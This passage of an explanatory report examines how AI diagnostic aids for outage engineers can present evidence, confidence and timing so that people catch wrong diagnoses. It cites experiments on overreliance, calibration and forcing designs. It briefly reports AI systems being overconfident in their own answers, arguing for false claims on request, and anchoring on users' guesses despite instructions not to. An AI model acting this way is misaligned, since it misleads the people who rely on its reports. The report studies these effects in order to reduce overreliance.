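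The people who read only passages saw no verdict, so they were closer to an engineer who receives a report of the system's state. These figures therefore don't show that passages protect people from a wrong verdict. People who saw both the passages and the explanation relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw the explanation alone, but they were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the passages.

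On these figures, explanations produce more correct judgments than passages if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. If accepting a wrong verdict does three times as much damage as rejecting a right one, explanations are the better choice only when the AI is right more than about 88% of the time. Explanations also save a minute and a half per claim, which matters more in an outage than it did to Si and colleagues' participants, who had no deadline.

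The ten passages totaled almost 1,900 words, far more than most people can read in two and a half minutes, so participants must have skimmed. An engineer who receives a link to the payment service's whole log also has too much to read in the time available. The link is more useful if it opens a query with the time range and server version already filled in.

### How engineering tools supply evidence

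*Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic aid at Huawei that selects evidence for the engineer. Half an hour of Huawei's logs can exceed two million lines. Conventional software first compares the lines that record errors with those that record successes and picks out values that are much more common among the errors. A language model then writes a ranked list of possible causes.

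Each report has an evidence section that reproduces the software's figures exactly. In one example, a particular server address appeared in 15.3% of error lines and no success lines. Engineers can confirm such a figure by querying the log database, which Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues say takes less than 30 seconds.

Copying the figures unchanged is a sensible precaution because the language model can misjudge them. In some of the tests, the software had isolated the true cause, but the model ranked a more interesting explanation above it. An engineer who read only the model's list would start with the wrong cause. Reading the figures as well gives the engineer a chance to notice the mistake.

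However, an engineer can confirm a figure without learning whether the diagnosis is right. Log-Insight flags a value if it appears in more than 1% of error lines and is more than three times as common in those lines as in success lines. Suppose that in the certificate case traffic was steady, every payment failed from 14:10, and an aid applied this rule to the half hour from 13:45 to 14:15.

The new version accounts for 50% of the errors, because it runs on half of the servers. It accounts for only 16% of the successes, because most of the successful payments took place before anyone had installed it. Since 50% is just over three times 16%, the aid would flag the harmless deployment. The engineer could confirm in 30 seconds that both figures are correct, but she needs to compare the old and new servers after 14:10, when payments were failing equally on both.

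The tool in *JustDiag!* keeps several possible causes open while it investigates. It breaks each cause into testable claims and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. It then ranks the causes by how much the support outweighs the contradictions. The final report lists the leading cause, the plausible alternatives, the evidence that conflicts with them, what is missing and what to check next.

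In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and storage problems. A version of the tool without these records diagnosed an overloaded disk and treated the case as resolved. The full version gave an application overwhelmed by connections as the most likely cause and kept two alternatives open. It also named a check that would help distinguish them and marked the case as stalled.

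Reports like these show what engineers could receive, but not whether it would help them catch errors. Huawei's operations team said that being able to verify the figures was the main reason they were willing to use Log-Insight, which is evidence that the evidence section encourages adoption. Nobody compared engineers with and without that section, or counted how many wrong diagnoses each group accepted. If the section mainly makes engineers comfortable with the tool, it could increase overreliance.

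In the evaluation of *JustDiag!*, a language model scored diagnoses of 66 real incidents. The full version averaged 57.7, and the version without the records averaged 51.0. No engineers took part. The full version was also slower, averaging 457 seconds per incident instead of 316. If it started when payments began to fail at 14:10, its report would arrive after 14:17.

The controlled experiments measured whether people caught errors, but their participants were solving mazes, answering questions or inspecting images, not diagnosing engineering faults. The Siemens workers came closest to the engineer's situation, although they were looking for visible defects rather than hidden causes.

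### Presenting rival causes and contrary evidence

Fok and Weld use a variation on the maze to show why evidence for a single answer may not be enough. Suppose an AI must identify the nearest of three exits and draws the route to its choice. A person can confirm that the route is valid but still can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, though they did not test this.

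A diagnosis poses the same difficulty, because the engineer needs to know that the deployment explains the failures better than other causes do. Suppose either the deployment or the certificate caused the failures, and she initially thinks there is an 80% chance it was the deployment. The table uses assumed probabilities to show how much each observation should change her estimate.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it if the deployment is the cause | Chance of seeing it if the certificate is the cause | Probability that the deployment is the cause |
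|---|---|---|---|
| Payments are failing on new servers | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Still 80% |
| Payments are failing on old servers too | 5% | 99% | 17% |
| Old servers are working normally | 95% | 1% | 99.7% |

The failures on the new servers are real and relevant, and a report could describe them at length, but they don't help the engineer determine which cause is right. For that, she can rely almost entirely on the old servers. An aid that lists rival causes should therefore give, for each serious rival, an observation that would distinguish it from the leading one.

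A ranked list of causes does not on its own give the engineer evidence to check, because it doesn't show what would change the order. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did worst with such a list. Log-Insight included the right cause among its first three suggestions in over 90% of test runs. But it put that cause first in most runs for only six of the 11 incidents, so an engineer has good reason to read past the first suggestion.

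Considering more candidate causes also takes time. *JustDiag!* varied the number of candidates on ten incidents. The diagnoses scored 63.6 with two candidates and 53.2 with four, while the average time rose from 449 seconds to 1,213. Ten incidents are too few to establish the best number, but the results provide no evidence that a longer list is safer.

Palod and colleagues had encouraging but uncertain results with two-sided explanations on exam questions. Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, with no verdict. This group relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw a single explanation, but was not significantly more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

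A language model will produce arguments for a false position if someone tells it to. In one example, ChatGPT had to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. It gave the arguments that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had visited, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim of more than 13. An engineer dealing with failing payments should not have to sort through arguments like these. The aid would be safer if it listed observations that don't fit the diagnosis, each with a link to the data, and wrote "None found" when there are none.

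The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed leaving out the recommendation. In this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, a person considers her own hypotheses and the aid supplies evidence for and against each. Fok and Weld suggest that this kind of design could stop people from fixing on one answer, but note that it may demand more time and effort.

Si and colleagues' two-sided format partly tests this idea, since it gave evidence on both sides without a recommendation. But the researchers chose the claims that participants judged, so the experiment can't show what happens when people pursue their own suspicions.

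In an outage, the approach would suit an engineer who already suspects a cause. If she remembers that a certificate was due for renewal, she could type "certificate" and see that it expired at 14:10. If she suspects the deployment, the aid could show her that the old servers are failing too. But an engineer with no idea of the cause would not know what to ask, so the aid should still offer a diagnosis or a report of the system's state.

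### Rewriting the payment incident

In the certificate case, an aid that wrongly blames the deployment could send this invented report in place of its original message:

> The 14:02 deployment is probably the cause. If so, servers on the old version are still taking payments. Since 14:10, 94% of payments have failed on both the new and old versions. Payments on the new version worked normally for eight minutes after the deployment, which does not fit this diagnosis.

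The second line provides the decisive check by setting the actual figures beside the prediction. This follows Romeo and Conti's advice to design explanations that prompt people to verify the output themselves.

Conventional software should fetch the two percentages and insert them unchanged, so the engineer can notice a conflict even if the model missed it.

The team can prepare a comparison in advance for each common type of diagnosis. For a deployment, the check would compare the old and new versions, and for a hardware fault it might compare the suspect machine with an identical one. The choice of check then doesn't depend on a model that may already have identified the wrong cause.

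For a mistaken rollback that wastes 25 minutes, the earlier checking rule gave a break-even error rate of 13% for a three-minute comparison. Reading this check takes about ten seconds, which lowers the rate to about 0.7%, so the engineer would almost never have a good reason to skip it.

The third line is weaker evidence. A deployment that breaks payments often does so at once, so eight minutes of normal service should make her hesitate. But in the deployment case the same delay would occur for an innocent reason, because the new version takes time to fill the servers' memory. There the report would read:

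> Likely cause: the 14:02 deployment.
> Check: if this is right, servers on the old version should still be taking payments. Since 14:10, 94% of payments have failed on the new version and 0.3% on the old version.
> Does not fit: payments on the new version worked normally for eight minutes after the deployment.

An engineer who gave the last line too much weight would reject a correct diagnosis and leave the faulty version running. The team should test the report with and without that line, using both correct diagnoses and planted errors. If the line leads engineers to reject many correct diagnoses and helps them catch few wrong ones, the team should remove it and keep the check.

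## Stating how uncertain the diagnosis is

The rewritten report begins with "Likely cause", which an engineer could take to mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. This matters most when there is no quick check. Comparing the old and new servers takes ten seconds and is almost always worth doing, so a percentage would rarely change what she does. The three-minute check is worth doing only if the error rate is above about 13%, and she can't tell from "likely" whether it is that high.

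### Why "right 80% of the time" is not enough

*Confidence calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with it are right. Suppose a team has reviewed 200 of its aid's past diagnoses, each with a stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

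An engineer who knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time will underrate half of its diagnoses and badly overrate the 40 in the 60% row. If a wrong rollback wastes 25 minutes and a three-minute check catches 90% of errors, she should check every time, and will spend an average of 3.5 minutes per incident on checks and wrong rollbacks. If she also sees the stated confidence and knows how often diagnoses at each level have been right, she can skip the check for the 95% group and reduce that average to about 2.6 minutes.

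Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of diagnoses that were right, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each group. Here the error is (100 × 0 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 10) / 200, or 3.5 percentage points.

To be useful, confidence figures need a low calibration error and also need to be higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. An aid that put 80% on all 200 diagnoses would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use the figure to decide which ones to check. The AUC measures how well confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC for the table is 0.78.

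### Updated confidence in the cockpit

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared telling pilots a decision aid's overall reliability with showing them its confidence in each case. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw its confidence, which the system kept updating.

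Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. The equivalent for an engineer is to look for another cause when payments still fail after a rollback, instead of rolling back something else.

According to slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, the display showed both the current confidence and how it had changed over time. An engineer can use the trend to see whether a diagnosis has become less likely since she acted on it. Suppose the aid gives a 75% chance that the deployment is the cause at 14:11, but 30% at 14:14, after data from the old servers arrive. If she began a rollback at 14:12, she can see from the drop that the evidence has since turned against that diagnosis. If she saw only the 30%, she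 might think the aid had never had much evidence.

McGuirl and Sarter compared the updated display with overall reliability, not with a single current figure, so it is a plausible guess that the trend itself helps. Fewer stalls could come from following more good advice, rejecting more bad advice, or both.

The same slides describe work by Okamura and Yamada on cues that appear only when a person's trust seems to need correcting. Every kind of cue they tried improved trust calibration compared with no cue. An engineer with several windows open may find it easier to use one message that confidence has dropped since she acted than a graph she has to watch.

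### What people infer from an ordinary explanation

If the aid gives no figure for its confidence, the engineer has to judge that confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. Participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, which participants did not see.

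The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, and they overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The explanations left out most of the usable information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

In the earlier experiment where people's confidence followed an answer's wording and rose with its length, the answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 for nine-word answers with no reasons.

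Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing responses, but it suggests that a short phrase can convey much of what an ordinary explanation omits, if the phrase is chosen reliably.

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

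Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

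*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) had already found the same pattern with an older type of AI. Its 72 online participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Some saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

Those participants chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing the prediction. Without confidence scores, they relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. So the scores calibrated trust but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final decisions.

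Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing people's errors with the AI's. When the AI's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few decisions. The cases where its confidence was low were also hard for people, whose own predictions were no better than the AI's. Each version of the experiment had nine people, so it could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

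A low figure therefore helps only someone who has a better option than following the aid. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could change their response and feel how the aircraft behaved. An on-call engineer can query the old servers. But if the report gives a figure of 50% for a fault in a supplier's network that she can't inspect, trying the suggested fix may still be her best option.

### Words, numbers and graded alarms

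Phrases that look interchangeable can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
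| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of the middle three phrases is uncertain. Still, a model that chooses its own phrase could change an engineer's decision even if the evidence stayed the same. A team that prefers words should use a short, fixed list of phrases and have software pick from it.

Numbers avoid that problem, but readers can disagree about what they mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". An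 engineer who reads "85% confident" this way will check the diagnosis less.

They then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, with or without a label, a percentage or sources. Answers marked as high-confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence. The differences between formats were also small. When participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell further on average if the chatbot had displayed high confidence. Participants only gave ratings and made no decisions, so the experiment does not show which format would make an engineer check the answer.

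Graded alarms show the system's level of confidence by colour or size. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), tested these with 41 students who looked for a military target in radar images. Each image appeared for one second, and then the aid displayed a red, orange or yellow bar to indicate 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present. These percentages matched how often a target was present.

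| Aid's confidence | Empty images reported as containing a target, clear pictures | Same, unclear pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 81% |
| 50% | 40% | 58% |
| 25% | 26% | 41% |
| No aid | 36% | 57% |

Students sensibly reported more targets when confidence was higher, but they also made more false reports. Any accurate confidence display has this drawback. Seeing "75%" encourages people to accept diagnoses of which a quarter are wrong, and makes those errors harder to catch. The students could not look at the image again, but an engineer can recheck the evidence, so her report should include it even when the confidence figure is high.

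Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the pictures were unclear and the confidence was 75%, the first group reported a target in about 20 of 24 images and the second in about 18. A vendor's description of its product could therefore change how engineers interpret the same confidence figure.

Explaining the uncertainty may add little to stating it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty. Their confidence did not depend on whether the AI explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or gave no explanation.

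A report can also mark which parts are doubtful. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance, but also led people to reject correct output more often. In another experiment they cite, programmers finished sooner when the software highlighted the code they would probably need to edit. In a diagnosis, highlighting "the database was healthy" would direct the engineer to a claim she can test. But the highlighting has to mark the claims most likely to be wrong, and highlighting a model's least probable words may only mark unusual names.

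No published experiment seems to have compared numbers, words, colours and highlighting for the same technical diagnoses under a deadline. The pilots and the students in the radar task had little time, but neither experiment varied the format. There is also little evidence about longer use. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, none of which formally measured whether people's reliance tracked an AI's accuracy over time. In one study, people's stated trust fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance fell less.

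### First-person doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression* (2024). Their 404 online participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, and for others, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

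People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who saw its answers without any doubt. People who saw doubt expressed impersonally answered 68% correctly, which was not significantly better than the group who saw no doubt. People without the AI did best, at 74%.

The researchers added the statement of doubt to answers at random, so it was as likely to appear with a right answer as a wrong one. The table shows its effect on the answers that included it.

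| Wording | Right answers accepted, without and with doubt | Wrong answers accepted, without and with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% and 89% | 56% and 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% and 83% | 67% and 52% |

Expressions of doubt mainly made people more cautious. On the sensitivity measure used earlier, people were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones with first-person doubt (d′ of 1.29) as without it (1.26), and slightly worse with impersonal doubt (0.91, compared with 1.18). Caution helped because the AI was wrong half the time. On these figures, randomly placed first-person doubt would lead to fewer correct judgments with any aid that is right more than about 74% of the time.

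*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly warns, based on earlier research, that hedging can change how much people rely on all of an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Expressing doubt is useful when the aid does it mostly for wrong diagnoses. If an aid added impersonal doubt to 60% of its wrong diagnoses and 10% of its right ones, and engineers reacted as these participants did, they would accept 58% of wrong diagnoses instead of 67%, and 94% of right ones instead of 95%. If it added the same phrase to every diagnosis, acceptance of right ones would fall much further.

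First-person wording also lowered how much people wanted to use the system, from 3.25 out of 5 to 2.91, while impersonal wording did not. Of the 186 people who saw the AI express doubt, 102 thought it meant the AI could not find or understand an answer. A few thought it was there to avoid blame. An engineer who sees "may be inaccurate" under every message could easily decide that the warning is there to avoid blame and stop reading it.

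Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person phrases such as "I am 60% confident that", but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with the system's users. In a fault report, a team might instead try stating the reason for the doubt, such as "Logs from the card processor are missing." This shows the engineer what to look for, however she reacts to an AI expressing doubt.

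### Where a language model's confidence comes from

All of this assumes that the aid has a reliable confidence figure to display. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. If the model must choose between A, B, C and D, a programmer can read the probability of each letter. A fault diagnosis has no fixed list of options, so the programmer can instead show the model its diagnosis, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". If the supplier doesn't expose these probabilities, the programmer can only ask the model for a confidence rating, either as a percentage or as a word such as "high".

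In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested these methods by giving four-option exam questions to six models with openly available weights. They found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant makes it more accurate but worse calibrated. When they measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters, this training and the chat format together raised the larger Qwen3 model's calibration error from 4 to 14 percentage points, and the average rise across the six models was about 16 points.

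They then showed each model the same answer in two ways, either as its own earlier response or as a suggestion from the user. The models gave higher confidence to an answer presented as their own, whether or not it was right:

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Average extra confidence in an answer presented as the model's own |
|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points |
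| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points |

This suggests a simple remedy. The software can start a new conversation, present the diagnosis as an engineer's suggestion, and ask how likely it is to be right, instead of asking "How sure are you?" In the experiments, this reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method.

The improvement may be smaller for a diagnostic aid. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would tend to improve calibration. An aid that is right 80% of the time would benefit less from such a general drop in confidence. The effect also varied, and the larger Llama model's stated percentages barely changed. The models tested are much weaker than the best now available, so a team should test the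 remedy on its own incidents.

No method of questioning a model can make up for evidence it doesn't have. In the certificate case, an aid that has not checked the old servers might reasonably give an 80% probability that the deployment is the cause, based on the timing alone. That figure could be well calibrated across all such incidents and still be useless for catching the wrong diagnosis in this one.

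### Repeated runs and past incidents

Another approach is to run the whole investigation several times and count how often the runs agree. If eight of ten runs identify the deployment as the cause, the report could give its confidence as 80%. The investigations can run in parallel, so they need not delay the report much. Disagreement between runs is a good reason for caution, but agreement can be misleading because some errors recur in every run, as they did in Lu and colleagues' tests.

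The team can correct for that by checking the aid's scores against past incidents. They record the raw score for each diagnosis, either a stated percentage or a count of agreeing runs, and later mark the diagnosis right or wrong. The report then shows how often past diagnoses with the same score were right. In the table of 200 diagnoses, a raw score of 60% would be reported as 50%. If all ten runs agreed, and the aid was right in 70% of past incidents where all ten agreed, the engineer would see 70%.

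The weakness of this method is that it needs many incidents. Getting 20 of 40 diagnoses right is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 65%, and a new type of fault has no history at all. The team also has to start again when the aid changes. Two or three broad levels are therefore better than a figure like 73%, which implies too much precision, and a count such as "20 of 40" shows the engineer how few incidents the estimate is based on.

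Agreement between repeated runs can change when an incident is unusual. Past results show how far to trust an aid that sounds equally sure every time. A team with enough past incidents should combine the two by measuring the agreement between runs, then checking its records for how often diagnoses with similar agreement were right.

### When to report "insufficient evidence"

Below some level of confidence, the aid should name no cause. Let S be the minutes a right diagnosis saves and C the minutes a wrong one costs, and suppose the engineer follows whatever the aid tells her. A diagnosis with probability q of being right is worth giving if

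q × S > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (S + C).

If a right diagnosis saves 15 minutes of searching and a wrong one wastes 25, the aid should name a cause only when it is more than 62.5% likely to be right. If a wrong one wastes two hours, the threshold rises to 89%. An engineer who can check a diagnosis quickly loses less time when it is wrong, so the threshold can be lower.

With a threshold of 62.5%, the aid in the table would withhold the 40 diagnoses in its 60% group. Engineers would lose 20 right diagnoses, which would have saved 300 minutes, and avoid 20 wrong ones, which would have wasted 500, so the team would gain 200 minutes. If the team also withheld the 80% group as a precaution, it would lose 45 right diagnoses, which would have saved 675 minutes, and avoid 15 wrong ones, which would have wasted 375. The team would lose 300 minutes by withholding this second group, more than it gained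 by withholding the first.

Security teams face a similar trade-off when software decides which alerts to pass to a person. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an analyst should investigate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being an attack. In their simulation with one simple model, lowering the threshold from 50% to this level and correcting the model's probabilities cut missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 but raised false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396.

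These results come from applying fixed rules to recorded data. Chowdhury and Tanvir planned a study with 40 students and practitioners but did not run it, so nobody knows whether analysts would follow the recommendations or tire of the extra alarms. They also credit a rule that forwards every highly uncertain alert, defined as one with a probability of 45% to 55%. Those alerts are already far above the 9% threshold, so the rule could not have changed any decision, and the results are due entirely to the lower threshold and the corrected probabilities.

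Most diagnostic aids probably name a cause too often. Tran and colleagues' models, for example, nearly always named one from a short summary alone. Since a model's own confidence is unreliable, a team can have conventional software withhold the diagnosis if the aid could not read a required log, if its runs disagree, or if its past accuracy for that type of fault is below the threshold. To keep these conditions from becoming too strict, the team should count how many withheld diagnoses would have been right.

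An "insufficient evidence" report should describe the state of the system and name the missing evidence, so that the engineer can look for it or wake the person who has access to it.

### Saying what the figure refers to

The twenty-word diagnosis suggested at the start gave "about 70%" for the 14:02 deployment. That figure could be the chance that the deployment was the cause, that the payment service was the faulty component, or that a rollback would fix the problem.

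The probability that a component is at fault can differ greatly from the probability that a deployment caused the fault, or that a rollback will fix it. In the certificate case, the fault is in the payment service, so an aid that is 90% sure of the component is right, but an engineer who takes the 90% as confidence that the deployment is the cause will be misled. A rollback can also fail even when the deployment was the cause, or temporarily relieve a fault that the deployment didn't cause.

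The report could therefore carry a statement like this invented one:

> The diagnosed cause is the 14:02 deployment. Of 60 past diagnoses with this score, 45 named the right cause and 54 named the right component. The score dates from 14:11, before the comparison of old and new servers. The chance that a rollback will work has not been estimated.

The last line is there because the figure goes out of date. Suppose the aid gives a 75% chance that the deployment is to blame, and the only other possible cause is the certificate. If payments then turn out to be failing on the old servers too, the probabilities assumed earlier for that observation reduce the chance to about 13%. If the report still showed "45 of 60" next to this result, the engineer might weigh the two against each other, when the result should have replaced the score.

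Software can prevent this by running the comparison first and withdrawing the diagnosis if the result contradicts it. At 14:12 the engineer would then read:

> There is not enough evidence to identify the cause. The 14:02 deployment is unlikely to be responsible, because 94% of payments have failed on both the old and new versions since 14:10. The certificates and the connection to the card processor have not been checked.

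## Choosing when to show the diagnosis and how to prepare its users

At 14:12, the engineer learned that the deployment was probably harmless, because the software had compared the old and new servers before it sent the report. If she had read "Root cause: the 14:02 deployment" first and seen the comparison two minutes later, she might already have begun the rollback. The team therefore has to choose an order for the report as well as its contents. The times in this table are rough guesses:

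| Sequence | What the engineer does | Extra time | Incidents it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis first | Reads the cause, then decides whether to check it | None | The action is quick and easy to undo |
| Own hypothesis first | Writes down a likely cause, then sees the aid's | 30 seconds or more | She knows the system, and a mistake would be expensive |
| Evidence first | Reads the state of the system, then the diagnosis | None if the aid is still working, otherwise 10 to 30 seconds | A simple comparison can rule out the likeliest cause |
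| Detail on request | Reads the diagnosis and one check, and opens the rest if she wants it | A few seconds per link | The fault is familiar |

### Reading the diagnosis first

An engineer who reads the diagnosis first starts from an answer and looks for reasons to reject it. The answer anchors her, so she is less likely to think of anything the aid left out.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, saw this happen with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that Hamburg airport had closed. One version of a decision aid recommended up to three other airports, with Hanover at the top. Hanover was a poor choice because other flights diverted from Hamburg would fill it up, but the aid did not account for traffic. Six of the eight pilots with this version chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one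 of the eight who had only a table of facts about the airports. The two pilots with recommendations who did consider traffic had both ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options.

Recommendations also saved less time than one might expect. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with recommendations were not significantly faster, apparently because they had to check the recommended airport from scratch.

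### Asking for the engineer's own hypothesis first

An engineer who has already written down a guess, such as "certificate?", can compare it with the AI's diagnosis. Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing functions* for designs that interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to delay an AI's suggestion with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

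| Design | Wrong suggestions followed | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% | 42% |

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. They reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and people without the AI still did far better on the questions it got wrong. Those errors were fairly easy to catch, because the AI had overlooked an ingredient that people could see in the picture.

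Overall accuracy barely changed, so the forcing designs must have made people do worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. At these rates, forcing would reduce the number of correct answers whenever the AI is right more than about 80% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured people's *need for cognition*, meaning how much they enjoy mental effort. With forcing, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed fell from 77% to 57% among those with a high need for cognition. It also fell among the rest, from 50% to 37%, but that drop could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who like to think, though the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing made both groups much better at picking the right ingredient, but only people with a high need for cognition improved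 significantly at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People with a high need for cognition wanted to use the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.44 versus 3.75 out of 5), while the others had no clear preference. Complaints about a forcing design may therefore come from the engineers who gain most from it.

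Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, however, people who answered before they saw the advice accepted wrong advice less often, with or without a timer.

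*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis. Some doctors saw its analysis first, while others wrote their own answers first.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. It also took slightly less time, averaging 631 seconds per case instead of 688. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so doctors could do well by following it closely. The scores do not measure how often either group accepted a wrong diagnosis.

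The trial also found that the AI can anchor on the person's answers. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Sometimes the doctor's answers influenced the model even though it had been instructed to disregard them. If an engineer types "probably the deployment" and the aid then agrees, she may mistake a repetition of her own guess for a second opinion. The software should record her hypothesis but keep it from the model until it has finished investigating.

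The wording of the question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although users thought it more helpful, and asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. In an outage, the equivalent of asking about assumptions is "What must be true if the deployment is the cause?" If an engineer answers "the old servers must be working," the decisive check is whether they are.

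### Showing the evidence while the aid is still working

Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of their aid that marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, during normal flight. In an emergency, one version kept marking problems and never recommended an airport, while the other began to make recommendations.

When Hamburg closed, four of the eight pilots with the first version and three of the eight with the second chose Hanover without considering traffic. Six of the eight with recommendations alone did the same, but the groups are too small to establish a difference. Speed was the clearer benefit, with pilots in the heart-attack scenario deciding 82 seconds sooner with the combined version than with only recommendations, though this difference was borderline statistically significant. Many had already chosen an airport in case something urgent happened, and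 the recommendation confirmed their choice.

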